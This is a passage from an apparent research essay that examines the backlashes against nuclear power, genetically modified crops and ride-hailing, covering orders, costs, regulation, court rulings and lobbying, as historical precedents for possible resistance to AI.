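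In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8 percent of American electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay that uses nuclear power as a precedent for halting AI. The actual share in 2000 was 19.8 percent. The backlash does not account for the whole gap, since much of the expected demand never appeared.

The timing also favors the economic explanation. Orders rose for two years after the Calvert Cliffs ruling, then fell by a third in 1974 and by another 86 percent in 1975, just after the oil shock. If the ruling had made reactors unattractive to utilities, orders would probably have fallen sooner.

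France is the main evidence on the other side, because it built more than 50 reactors despite high interest rates and the same oil shock. So slow growth and expensive credit didn't make a collapse inevitable. But France differed from the United States in more than its politics. It had little coal or oil of its own, and its state-owned utility could borrow with government backing and repeat the same few designs. American utilities were numerous, often small, and bought many different designs.

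Slower demand was probably the main cause of the collapse in American orders, but the backlash had more influence on what happened next. By the early 1980s, a utility with a half-built reactor faced new safety rules, contested hearings and a state commission that might refuse to let it recover its money. Utilities canceled 71 reactors from 1979 onward. Slower demand made these plants easier to give up, but the risk of endless delay made them financially riskier to finish and gave utilities a reason not to order again when demand recovered.

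### The reactor cost debate

Rising costs are the other rival explanation, but they are less independent of the backlash because opponents may have helped to raise them. Costs normally fall as an industry gains experience. *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates* (Lang, 2017) compared costs in seven countries and found that they stopped falling and began to rise quickly in the late 1960s and 1970s.

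Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, blames regulation and public opposition, and estimates that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. He also describes how slowing construction can slow the technology itself: with fewer plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, and high costs then discouraged further orders. Regulators had little reason to break this cycle, because they would take the blame for approving a bad reactor but get no credit for approving a good one.

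The factor of ten is too much to attribute to the backlash. Costs in some places began rising before Calvert Cliffs, when opposition was still mostly local. Engineering experience also led to some of the new rules. For instance, the NRC tightened fire protection after a worker with a candle started a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and it would likely have done so without any protesters.

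*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus, contains the largest set of reactor costs, covering 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58 percent of all those ever built. Overnight costs rose steeply in the United States but much more gently in many other countries, and they fell in some places and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive. If they are right, something about the United States drove its costs up, and the backlash is one possible cause.

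Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler criticized the study in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016). They objected that overnight costs leave out interest and accused Lovering and her colleagues of choosing data selectively, including by overlooking problems with the French figures. They also argued that early experimental and demonstration reactors should be excluded from the comparison because they can distort the trend.

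The most important objection here is that overnight costs exclude interest. A lawsuit that delays a finished plant for five years may barely change its overnight cost while adding hundreds of millions of dollars to the final bill. Overnight costs help show whether reactors became harder to build, but they leave out much of the damage from delay, so they would tend to understate the effect of a backlash that worked mainly through delay.

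Nordhaus gives Three Mile Island a larger role. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* was written by one of the study's authors for the Breakthrough Institute, the research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked. It states that delays and costs soared after the accident for the plants then under construction, about a third of the American fleet, and that the United States stopped building reactors as a result. The rise in delays is plausible, but the second claim gets the order wrong, because new orders had all but ended by 1975, before the accident.

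Even complete cost data wouldn't show how much the backlash added to construction costs. If regulators change a rule halfway through construction, engineers redraw the plans and crews wait, but the added cost is the same whether public pressure forced the change or regulators would have made it anyway. The backlash's share of the cost increase is therefore unknown, though it probably caused some of the increase but not most of it.

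### Germany after Fukushima

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three of its reactors melted down. Four days later, German Chancellor Angela Merkel announced that the country's seven oldest operating reactors would shut down for three months. They never restarted, and neither did an eighth that was already offline. In June, parliament voted to close the remaining nine by the end of 2022. Japan shut down its own reactors more gradually, and the last stopped in May 2012.

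Germany could act this quickly because opponents of nuclear power had been organizing for decades. Veterans of protests like the one at Wyhl had helped found the Green Party, which entered the national government in 1998 and negotiated a phase-out that became law in 2002. Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the Fukushima accident, and the movement was already fighting that decision. On March 12, about 60,000 people formed a human chain between Stuttgart and a nearby nuclear plant, in a protest planned before the earthquake.

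Merkel also faced an election on March 27 in Baden-Württemberg, home to Wyhl. Her party lost control of the state, and a Green became premier of a German state for the first time. The accident gave her a reason to reverse an unpopular policy, and she could return to the old phase-out law. A country without an anti-nuclear movement, an anti-nuclear party and a recent phase-out law could hardly have changed course in four days.

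German courts later ruled that the order to shut the Biblis plant had been unlawful, partly because officials, in their hurry, hadn't given its owner a proper hearing. Utilities also won compensation for some of their losses under the phase-out, but no reactors reopened as a result. The last three plants closed in April 2023, after a short extension during the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

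The first shutdowns came four days after the trigger event, but 36 years after the occupation at Wyhl. The four-day delay therefore can't be used to predict how quickly a new movement would act after its first disaster.

### The reversal

American opinion of nuclear power recovered well before construction did. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.*, from March 2025, reports that 61 percent favored using it for electricity, one point below the record set in 2010. In 1994, when nobody was ordering reactors, 57 percent already favored it. A majority opposed it only once in that series, in 2016. Nationwide hostility therefore can't explain why the lack of orders lasted so long, though hostility near the plants might.

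Utilities began building new reactors in the 2010s. Two opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024, years late and at more than twice their original budget, while the owners of a similar project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017. Construction problems and cheap natural gas caused much of the industry's difficulty in this period, and protest contributed little.

Demand for electricity is now growing again. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) reports that the Department of Energy is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants: Palisades in Michigan, Duane Arnold in Iowa and the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island. All three closed largely because their electricity seemed too expensive, and two now have contracts with technology companies that will pay extra for it. No commercial reactor is known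 to have generated power again after its owner began decommissioning it. Palisades is the closest to doing so. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported that all its fuel was loaded by November 30, 2026, but its owner still had to test its systems and start the reactor.

Plans for new reactors are much larger and less certain. In June 2026 the government conditionally committed $17.5 billion in loans to buy parts that take a long time to make for up to ten Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, the model used at Vogtle, according to World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026). A $120 billion framework with South Korea followed in October. It covers eight large reactors, but World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026) reported that the partners hadn't yet named the sites.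 The Energy Information Administration's historical count included a reactor only once a utility or government agency had ordered its steam supply system, so it would be premature to add these eight to the table.

The control points have also loosened. The NRC (2026) approved construction of a small reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, after a 14-month review, and by November it had issued three construction permits for advanced reactors within the year. Some states have repealed their restrictions. Kentucky did so in 2017, and a developer now proposes a 6.6-gigawatt nuclear campus there (Patel, 2026). In Italy, where voters had rejected nuclear power in referendums after both Chernobyl and Fukushima, the Senate approved a return to it in September 2026.

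The return of demand has revived plans to build reactors, which decades of fairly favorable polls did not do. This supports the view that economics mattered a great deal in the 1970s too. Local resistance hasn't disappeared. In Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), a record 46 percent of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear energy, but 53 percent would oppose a plant in their own area. More people, seven in ten, oppose a local AI data center, according to Gallup's *Energy* summary. Cameco, which owns 49 percent of Westinghouse, expects the reactors in the South Korean deal to go on federal sites, where local governments usually have less power to stop them.

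## Genetically modified crops, 1994 to the present

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. Like nuclear reactors, they need government approval, but farmers can plant an approved seed across a continent within a few seasons without a license for each field. Opponents therefore had to block approval or persuade food companies not to buy the harvest. In Europe, they did both within five years of the first sale.

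### The European reaction, 1996 to 1999

The Californian company Calgene began selling the first GM food crop, a slow-softening tomato called the Flavr Savr, in May 1994. American campaigners had organized against it before it reached the shops. The tomato failed within a few years, mainly because it cost too much to grow and ship.

In February 1996 Sainsbury's and Safeway began selling the first GM food in British supermarkets, a purée made from GM tomatoes. The cans had a clear label and cost less than the ordinary kind, and shoppers bought about 1.8 million of them over the next three years.

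On March 20, 1996, the British government announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. Ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe. The announcement gave Europeans a reason to doubt officials who vouched for food, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Two weeks later the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved imports of soybeans that Monsanto had engineered to survive its weedkiller Roundup.

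The first shipments arrived that November, and Greenpeace protested at the ports. American exporters had mixed the GM beans with ordinary ones and refused European retailers' requests to keep them apart. A large share of processed food contained soy, including bread, margarine and chocolate, so shoppers couldn't avoid the new beans the way they could avoid the purée.

In December 1996 the European Commission decided to approve an insect-resistant maize over the objections of most member states. Austria banned the maize in February 1997, less than three years after the Flavr Savr tomato went on sale, and the ban was the first binding restriction of the European backlash. In April about 1.2 million Austrians, a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food.

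In March 1998 Iceland, a frozen-food chain, became the first British retailer to promise to remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. After approving GM crops that April, the European Commission approved no more for several years, apart from two GM carnations in October.

On August 10, 1998, the biochemist Árpád Pusztai said on British television that rats fed GM potatoes had poor growth and weakened immune systems. His employer, the Rowett Institute in Scotland, suspended him two days later. The potatoes were experimental, and nobody planned to sell them. The affair became a national scandal only in February 1999, when some 20 scientists publicly defended Pusztai and newspapers ran weeks of stories about "Frankenstein food". The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, concluded in June that his experiments were too flawed to show any harm.

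In March 1999 Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's said they would remove GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and Sainsbury's joined Carrefour of France and several other European chains to find non-GM supplies. Tesco and the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé followed in the last week of April. In June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labeling GM products and tracing them through the food chain.

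The Pusztai affair was a trigger event, but it can't have started the backlash, because Austria had acted against GM products 18 months before the broadcast and the British supermarket chain Iceland had done so five months before it. The affair probably made the larger British chains act sooner.

### Approval, labels and shelves

The EU never passed a law suspending approvals. Under a directive from 1990, a company applied to one member state, and if others objected, national representatives voted on the case. Larger countries had more votes. Approval needed 62 of the 87, so any group with 26 could prevent it. The five governments that made the June declaration had 30:

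10 (France) + 10 (Italy) + 5 (Greece) + 3 (Denmark) + 2 (Luxembourg) = 30.

Even so, if ministers deadlocked, the Commission could legally approve the crop itself, as it had done with the maize. After the reaction to that decision, it stopped approving crops without ministers' support. The moratorium thus depended on both a blocking minority and Commission officials who no longer wanted to override it. It ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a sweet corn, a month after the new rules on labeling and tracing took effect.

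Those rules required a label on any food with an ingredient that was more than 0.9 percent GM, even if no test could detect the altered DNA in the finished product. Meat, milk and eggs from animals raised on GM feed needed no label. Labeling hadn't hurt sales of the tomato purée in 1996, but after 1999 few manufacturers would risk a GM label, and most removed GM ingredients from their recipes. As a result, European shoppers seldom had a chance to refuse GM food at the shelf.

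Supermarkets had little to gain from selling GM soy and risked losing customers over it. Suppose a chain has annual sales of £10 billion and a 5 percent profit margin, and would pay £10 million a year to replace its GM ingredients. If 2 percent of its customers left for a rival, it would lose £200 million in sales and £10 million in profit. Replacing the ingredients is worthwhile if managers expect to lose more than 2 percent of customers otherwise. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a minority too small to win an election could change what a shop sold.

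A handful of chains sold most of Britain's groceries, and each could also change its contracts without hearings or a vote, so it had fewer people to persuade than a legislature did. Once one chain had promised to remove GM ingredients, its rivals faced questions about why they had not. The chains could get non-GM soybeans from Brazil, where a court case kept GM soy officially off the market until 2003. This fits the pattern Pi and colleagues found in disputes over AI, where campaigns won quickly if the institution under pressure had an easy alternative.

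### Why the United States went the other way

American farmers planted GM seed on about 7 percent of their soy acreage in 1996 and a smaller share of their maize acreage. By 2024 the shares were 96 percent for soy and 94 percent for maize. The table compares this growth with the total area of GM crops in the world and in the EU.

| Year | GM share of US soy | GM share of US maize | World GM area (million hectares) | EU GM area (million hectares) |
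|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 54% | 25% | 44.2 | 0.03 |
| 2006 | 89% | 61% | 102.0 | 0.06 |
| 2013 | 93% | 90% | 175.2 | 0.15 |
| 2019 | 94% | 92% | 190.4 | 0.11 |

One common explanation is that Americans trusted their regulators more than Europeans did. *Worlds Apart?* (1999), by George Gaskell, Martin Bauer and colleagues, compared surveys from both sides of the Atlantic and found that they did. In September 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a GM maize approved only as animal feed, in American taco shells, and companies recalled hundreds of products. The GM share of American maize barely rose the next year, from 25 to 26 percent, but it reached 34 percent in 2002. A similar discovery in Europe would probably have done more damage. But BSE can't explain all of Europe's distrust, because Austria's maize ban came four years before the country found its first case of the disease, in 2001.

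American and European farmers also had different interests. The first GM crops suited the large soy and maize farms of the American Midwest, where they saved labor and pesticide. Europe grew little soy, and the corn borer, which the GM maize was designed to resist, did serious damage there only in some regions. Spain had one of the worst infestations and has grown most of the EU's GM maize. European livestock farmers could still import the GM soy they needed for feed. Restrictions were thus strictest where few European farmers had much to lose. Farmers' interests explain who planted the crops better than why shoppers objected.

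American law gave opponents fewer ways to block GM crops than EU law did. American regulators judged a crop by its traits rather than by how scientists had made it. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration said it would treat most GM foods like any others, with no special label. Vermont required labels in July 2016, but Congress preempted the state's law within the month and replaced it with a weaker national one. The EU required special approval for every GM organism and let each member state object. These rules made a halt possible, but they don't explain why the EU stopped approving GM organisms, since it had already approved 18 under the 1990 directive and the directive's text hadn't changed.

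These explanations are hard to rank because Europe and the United States differed in all three respects at once. The most plausible account combines them. Distrust gave people a reason to object, the EU's procedures gave a few governments a veto, and most European farmers had little reason to fight back. The protesters' influence is also a matter of judgment, since governments might have responded to BSE without them.

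American opponents did win where they could influence a few large buyers. Monsanto had sold an insect-resistant potato since 1995, but McDonald's and the main makers of frozen fries rejected it around 2000. Monsanto stopped selling it in 2001, though regulators still considered it safe.

### The WTO ruling

In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the EU's moratorium at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had halted approvals between June 1999 and August 2003, causing "undue delay" in breach of trade rules. It also ruled against bans that six member states had imposed on crops the EU had already approved. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe, and it left the EU free to require approval for each crop.

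The ruling had little effect on planting. In December 2006, a month after the WTO adopted it, European environment ministers refused to make Austria lift its bans. In early 2008, France banned the only GM maize its farmers were growing, and Germany banned it in 2009. The EU approved a GM potato for cultivation in 2010, but its maker, BASF, stopped selling it two years later for lack of demand. In 2015, the EU gave member states a formal right to forbid GM cultivation, and 19 of them used it for all or part of their territory.

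The area planted with GM crops in the EU grew after 2006, but nearly all of it was planted with a maize approved in 1998, before the moratorium that the panel ruled against. The complaining countries could have imposed tariffs if the EU didn't comply, but a trade ruling couldn't force supermarkets to stock GM products.

### What slowed

Cultivation in Europe hardly began, and in 2019 the EU had about 0.06 percent of the world's GM crop area. Research there also declined. The European Commission's research center reported in 2003 that applications for field trials had fallen by about three quarters since 1998, and that about three in five of the private organizations it surveyed had canceled GM projects. In 2012 BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina.

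Some of this activity moved abroad instead of stopping. BASF continued its research in another country, and Europe kept using GM crops grown elsewhere. The EU imports roughly 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soy meal a year, mostly GM and mostly for animal feed. Import approvals also recovered after 2004, but cultivation approvals did not.

Worldwide, the area planted with GM crops nearly tripled during the moratorium, from about 28 million hectares in 1998 to 81 million in 2004. If the backlash slowed the technology globally, the effect shows more in which crops spread than in the total area. Soy, maize, cotton and canola make up almost all of that area, and people mostly use them for feed, fiber, fuel or oil. GM wheat, rice and potatoes, which people eat more directly, have barely spread. Technical difficulty may explain part of the gap, but Monsanto's GM potato was already on the market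 when buyers rejected it.

### Foreign buyers

Europe's resistance also affected farmers abroad who exported their crops. Monsanto developed a wheat that tolerated the herbicide Roundup, but shelved the wheat in 2004 after North American growers feared losing customers in Europe and Japan. Grain elevators mix wheat from many farms, so a foreign buyer who refused GM wheat might refuse the whole harvest. Even farmers who would never have planted the new variety therefore had a reason to oppose it.

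Fear of GM crops also affected countries much poorer than those in Europe. Zambia refused GM maize sent as food aid during a shortage in 2002. Its government cited health risks, but it also worried that farmers would plant the grain and lose sales to Europe. These exports were a small part of Zambia's economy and the need for food was greater, so trade alone is a weak explanation for the refusal. European skepticism had also made the health fears more credible.

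### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the most disputed case of resistance spreading to poorer countries. Ordinary rice plants make beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A, in their leaves but not in their grain. Scientists added two genes that restart production in the grain, turning it yellow. They intended the rice for countries where vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children, and produced a prototype in 1999. Opponents, led by Greenpeace, called it an industry ploy to win acceptance for other GM crops and argued that better diets and supplements would work sooner.

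In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, Wesseler and Zilberman (2014) tried to measure what the delay had cost India. In their model, a government compares the known health benefits of the rice with a "perceived cost", which covers anything that makes officials hesitate, from doubts about safety to fear of losing votes. The government doesn't know when it will learn whether this cost is real. If the chance of learning is *h* per year, it expects to wait 1/*h* years, or ten years if *h* is 10 percent. It then learns either that the cost is zero, with probability *q*, or that the cost is as high as feared, with probability 1 − *q*.

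A government that delays approving Golden Rice can avoid a mistake that it couldn't undo, but people go without the health benefits in the meantime. Wesseler and Zilberman calculated that India's delay made sense only if its government perceived the cost of approval as at least $199 million a year. They also estimated that the delay led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade, and they took both figures as a measure of the opposition's power.

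The weakness of this method is that it infers the perceived cost from the delay instead of observing it. It uses whatever cost would make the delay look rational, so it attributes delay from any other cause to the opposition. The health estimate also assumes that farmers could have started planting in 2002. The benefits in the model grow slowly at first, as seed spreads, so a 2007 start would remove more than half of the loss over the same decade.

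Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover argued that Golden Rice wasn't ready. Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* (2016) summarizes their argument that breeders were still struggling to make it yield as well as existing varieties, and that nobody had yet asked Philippine regulators to approve it for farmers. Activists had destroyed a test plot in 2013, but it was one small plot among many. The Philippines had meanwhile greatly reduced vitamin A deficiency by other means.

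Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that regulation had helped to cause the breeding problems. Regulators separately approve each "event", a particular insertion of the new genes. Because each approval is expensive, developers chose one event and bred it into local varieties instead of testing many at once. The project's history gives this some support. The first event breeders concentrated on performed badly in the field, and they had to start again with another. But developers might have made the same choice even under lighter rules to save money, and opponents aren't always responsible for strict rules.

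Court records give firmer evidence for the later years. The Philippine Supreme Court halted GM field trials and new permits in December 2015 and reversed itself in 2016, as ISAAA's *USDA GAIN Releases Philippine Biotechnology Update* (2016) reports. In July 2021 the government issued a permit to grow Golden Rice commercially. According to the Australian National University's *Opening pathways to transformative change* (2026), this was the first full approval of the crop anywhere, and planting began in seven provinces. In April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the permit, according to PhilRice (2024), the state institute that developed the local version. Farmers' groups and Greenpeace had brought the case under a procedure that protects the constitutional right to a healthy environment.

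The appeals court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). Any new crop would struggle to meet that standard. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court, which had not ruled by April 2026.

Opponents are therefore clearly responsible for the halt since 2024, when a court stopped a crop that regulators had approved and farmers were growing. The evidence that they caused the delay before 2016 is much weaker, since the rice had serious technical problems in those years. The estimate of 1.4 million life-years covers only that earlier period.

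Export markets can't explain the Philippine case, because the country is a major rice importer. Opponents there relied on local farm groups, an international campaign organization and a favorable legal standard. They succeeded against only some GM crops. Manila Bulletin reports that GM maize, most of which goes to animal feed, covered 741,000 hectares by February 2025, up from about 11,000 two decades earlier. ISAAA, which promotes biotechnology, reports in *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) that regulators approved another GM rice, with added iron and zinc, for commercial growing in April 2026. The approval suggests that the Golden Rice ruling did not close the market to every similar crop.

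### Europe's rules on new genomic techniques

Newer methods have reopened the argument in Europe. CRISPR, a tool described in 2012, lets scientists change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without adding genes from another species. In July 2018, in a case brought by French farm and environmental groups, the EU's highest court ruled that plants made by such methods fell under the existing GM law, so the backlash of the 1990s also restricted a technology developed later.

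The EU has partly reversed that result. Its legislators adopted Regulation 2026/1388, on plants made with "new genomic techniques" (NGTs), on June 17, 2026. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on July 16, 2026, but will apply only from July 17, 2028. Until then, the old GM rules cover these plants. The Commission must also adopt detailed rules on applications before the new system can work.

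The European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026) describes the regulation's two categories. Category 1 plants have only a limited number of changes, of kinds that conventional breeding could have produced. Once officials have verified this, the plants are exempt from most GM rules. Seed bags must carry a label, but food made from the crop need not. Category 2 plants have larger or more complex changes. They still need a risk assessment, approval and labels, and member states can still ban their cultivation. Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

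Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce their own insecticide can't qualify for category 1, however small the genetic change. The soy and maize that set off the original backlash had these traits, so the reform leaves the first generation of GM crops about as restricted as before. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) points out that the EU still has no simpler route for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms.

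For category 1 crops, the new rules weaken two of the old controls. Member states can no longer block each approval, and campaigners lose the food label that made retailers nervous. Supermarkets could still require their suppliers to avoid these crops, since the seed labels would let farmers and traders keep them separate. Whether supermarkets do so may depend on whether shoppers care about an ingredient they can't identify.

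Opposition remains strong in some of the same places. Austria, which imposed the first ban in 1997, was one of six countries to vote against the regulation in the Council of the EU, where national ministers meet. Germany, Belgium and Bulgaria abstained. Slovakia, another of the six, has since asked the EU's highest court to strike the regulation down, and a group led by German organic plant breeders has filed a separate suit, according to *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* by GMWatch, which campaigns against GM food. Neither suit suspends the regulation unless the court orders it. If the regulation takes effect on schedule, the first category 1 crops could reach European farmers about 34 years after the Flavr Savr went on sale.

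## Ride-hailing and robotaxis, 2010 to the present

Uber carried passengers first and argued with regulators later, whereas a company in Europe needed official approval before it could sell a genetically modified crop. Uber launched in San Francisco in July 2010 as UberCab, with ten drivers and a phone app that let people order a licensed limousine at short notice. Within a few years, Uber and its rivals were also sending amateur drivers in their own cars, a business that became known as ride-hailing.

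### San Francisco, 2010 to 2013

Taxi drivers complained about UberCab at a public meeting in September 2010, and on October 19 San Francisco's transportation agency ordered the company to stop. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses limousines, sent a similar order the next day. Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. *How Ridesourcing went from 'Rogue' to Mainstream in San Francisco* (Flores Dewey and Rayle, 2016) found no evidence that Uber ever answered the state's order or that the CPUC tried to enforce it. Official resistance appeared only three months after UberCab's launch, but the orders weren't binding restrictions because they didn't stop the service.

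In 2012 two new companies, Sidecar and Lyft, let people without a commercial license carry passengers in their own cars. California exempted carpools from its permit rules if the driver was going that way anyway and wasn't trying to make a profit. The companies claimed this exemption and asked passengers for "donations" instead of fares. In November the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2012) issued citations of $20,000 each to Lyft, Sidecar and Uber for operating illegally. Uber (2012) replied that all its drivers in the state had the proper licenses, but it soon began using drivers without commercial licenses too.

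The state then backed down. In January 2013 the CPUC suspended its order and citation against Uber in return for proof of insurance and background checks on drivers (CPUC 2013). That September it created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies and did not limit their fares or number of drivers.

San Francisco was an easy place for ride-hailing companies to overcome opposition. In a 2001 test, people who phoned for a taxi had only a 40 percent chance of getting one. A 1978 ballot measure had left the taxi industry fragmented and politically weak. Mayor Ed Lee, who wanted to attract technology companies, protected ride-hailing from the city's own regulators. By about 2015, people in the Bay Area were taking an estimated 50,000 ride-hailing trips a day, compared with 22,000 taxi trips.

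### Paris, London and New York

Taxi drivers elsewhere were better organized. Uber launched UberPop, a service with unlicensed drivers, in Paris in February 2014. France outlawed such services that October, but Uber kept UberPop running while it challenged the law in court. In June 2015 taxi drivers blocked roads to the Paris airports and attacked cars they took for Ubers. Police detained two Uber executives a few days later, and the company suspended UberPop in France on July 3. The ban restricted Uber to licensed drivers, but the company kept operating in France.

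A Barcelona taxi association won a broader ruling in December 2017. Uber had argued that it was a digital intermediary, which would have protected it from many national rules. The EU's highest court held that Uber provided a transport service, so member states could regulate it as one. But Uber had already stopped using unlicensed drivers in most of Europe, and the ruling changed little about how it operated.

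In September 2017, London's transport authority refused to renew Uber's license, partly because of how the company reported serious crimes and checked its drivers. About 3.5 million people used Uber in London, and more than 850,000 signed a petition supporting it. The law let Uber keep operating while it appealed, and a magistrate granted it a 15-month license in June 2018. The authority refused again in November 2019, after finding that unauthorized drivers had used other people's accounts for at least 14,000 trips. Uber appealed, kept operating and won again in September 2020.

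New York City slowed the industry on its second attempt. In 2015 Mayor Bill de Blasio proposed a temporary cap on new for-hire vehicles. Uber added a feature to its app showing customers how long they might wait under his plan, Governor Andrew Cuomo sided with the company, and de Blasio dropped the idea. By 2018 the number of for-hire vehicles had grown from about 63,000 to more than 100,000. The price of a medallion, the permit needed to run a yellow taxi, had fallen from over $1 million to less than $200,000, and several indebted drivers had killed themselves. In August 2018 the city stopped issuing most new vehicle licenses, and later extended the halt.

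City records show about 20.2 million app-based trips in February 2019 and 21.7 million in February 2020. Allowing for the leap day, trips grew about 4 percent, far more slowly than before. The cap probably explains part of the slowdown, but New York also introduced minimum pay for drivers in early 2019, and growth may have been slowing anyway. The cap, which came about seven years after Uber reached the city, left the existing fleet in place.

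### Why growth continued

Uber reported 1.8 billion trips worldwide in 2016, 5.2 billion in 2018 and 11.3 billion in 2024, including food deliveries. Its service was often cheaper and more reliable than a taxi, and investors paid for years of losses. These advantages would have attracted customers whatever regulators did, but Uber's tactics also made the company hard to stop.

Uber entered cities before their rules were settled, so it could grow while officials decided which agency was responsible. The number of Uber drivers in the United States more than doubled every six months between 2012 and 2014, according to a study that Uber commissioned, cited by Flores Dewey and Rayle. At that rate, a regulator who took two years to win a case would face a company with at least 16 times as many drivers. Appeals also helped Uber if it could keep operating until they ended, because they gave it more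 time to grow.

As Uber grew, it also gained customers who would defend it. In 2010 a customer, @mikerowan, petitioned against San Francisco's order in *Let UberCab be Uber* and urged other riders to speak up. Mokyr thought consumers were usually too scattered to defend a new technology against organized producers. Uber overcame this problem by later organizing such appeals itself, since it could reach its supporters through the app they used to order rides.

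Where a city still resisted, the companies asked the state to overrule it. Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016, according to a report by the labor advocacy group NELP quoted in The Nation. *Uber and Lyft Lobby Their Way to Deregulation and Preemption* (The Regulatory Review, 2018) reports that the two companies persuaded 41 state legislatures to pass laws in their favor within four years. In May 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring fingerprint checks for drivers, although the companies had spent more than $8 million campaigning against it. Uber and Lyft left the city and returned a year later, when Texas preempted local rules. AI companies have since sought preemption of state AI laws.

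NELP argues that the companies deliberately created local crises so that legislators would step in. That describes Austin fairly well but not San Francisco, where Flores Dewey and Rayle argue that lobbying alone can't explain the outcome. The companies were still small in 2012 and 2013, and the officials who protected them had their own reasons for doing so.

### AB5 and Proposition 22

Drivers' legal status threatened the business more than taxi regulation did. Uber treated them as independent contractors, who have no right to a minimum wage, overtime or unemployment insurance. California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 5 (AB5) in September 2019, nine years after Uber's launch. It wrote into law a test that the state's supreme court had adopted the year before. A worker counts as an employee unless the company can prove all of the following:

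- the worker is free from the company's control;
- the work falls outside the company's usual business;
- the worker has an independent business or trade of the same kind.

The second condition was the hardest for Uber, which would have to show that driving passengers wasn't its usual business. AB5 took effect in January 2020, but Uber and Lyft didn't reclassify their drivers. In August a judge ordered them to, and they threatened to shut down in California. An appeals court let them continue as before while it considered the case.

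By then the companies had put their own law on the November ballot. Proposition 22 kept drivers as contractors but gave them some benefits, including a guarantee of 120 percent of the minimum wage for "engaged" time, which runs from accepting a ride to completing it. Waiting for a request didn't count. In 2021 the state minimum wage for large employers was $14, so the guarantee was $16.80 per engaged hour. A driver who spent 60 percent of an hour engaged was guaranteed

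0.6 × $16.80 = $10.08,

plus 30 cents for each engaged mile to help pay for the car. An employee would have been owed at least $14 for the hour, provided that waiting counted as work, and repayment of driving expenses. Many drivers earned more than the guarantee, so the example shows the difference in legal protection and not in typical pay.

Proposition 22 passed with 58.6 percent of the vote. The companies' side raised about $205 million, or roughly $21 for each yes vote. The opposition, led by unions, raised about $19 million, or less than $3 for each no vote. According to a news headline listed in GMSR's *California Supreme Court Watch*, the companies spent $224 million, but this appears to be the total for both sides. The money surely helped, though we can't tell how people would have voted without it. Voters also had their own reason to support the measure, since the companies had warned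 of higher fares and longer waits if it failed.

In 2021 a group of drivers and the Service Employees International Union challenged Proposition 22 in court, as Reed Smith's *California Supreme Court upholds Prop 22* recounts. A trial judge struck it down that August, but it stayed in force during the appeal. An appeals court restored most of it in March 2023, and the state's supreme court unanimously upheld drivers' contractor status on July 25, 2024. According to At the Lectern's *Supreme Court rejects a challenge to Prop. 22, defers judgment on another* (2024), the justices did not decide one other challenge to the measure.

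AB5 therefore never turned Uber's California drivers into employees, but its opponents had to offer drivers benefits to defeat it. In October 2025, California gave the drivers the right to unionize while remaining contractors, in a deal that also cut the insurance that ride-hailing companies had to buy.

### What resistance changed

Ride-hailing became a regulated industry almost everywhere, though often under rules the companies could accept. By 2018, 49 American states had statewide rules, according to Theall's *Dear Ms. Councilwoman, "What Can You Do About Uber in the City?"*. Florida's 2017 law stopped cities from charging fees or requiring permits, but also required background checks and insurance of up to $1 million.

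From 2019 New York State charged passengers an extra $2.75 on most app-based trips in the busiest part of Manhattan. The city's minimum pay for drivers also raised the companies' costs.

A few countries forced Uber out. It left Hungary in 2016 and Denmark in 2017, after both tightened their taxi laws. Uber returned to Hungary in 2024 and to Denmark in 2025 by working with licensed taxi companies. The backlash kept Uber out of these countries for about eight years and changed how it operated when it returned.

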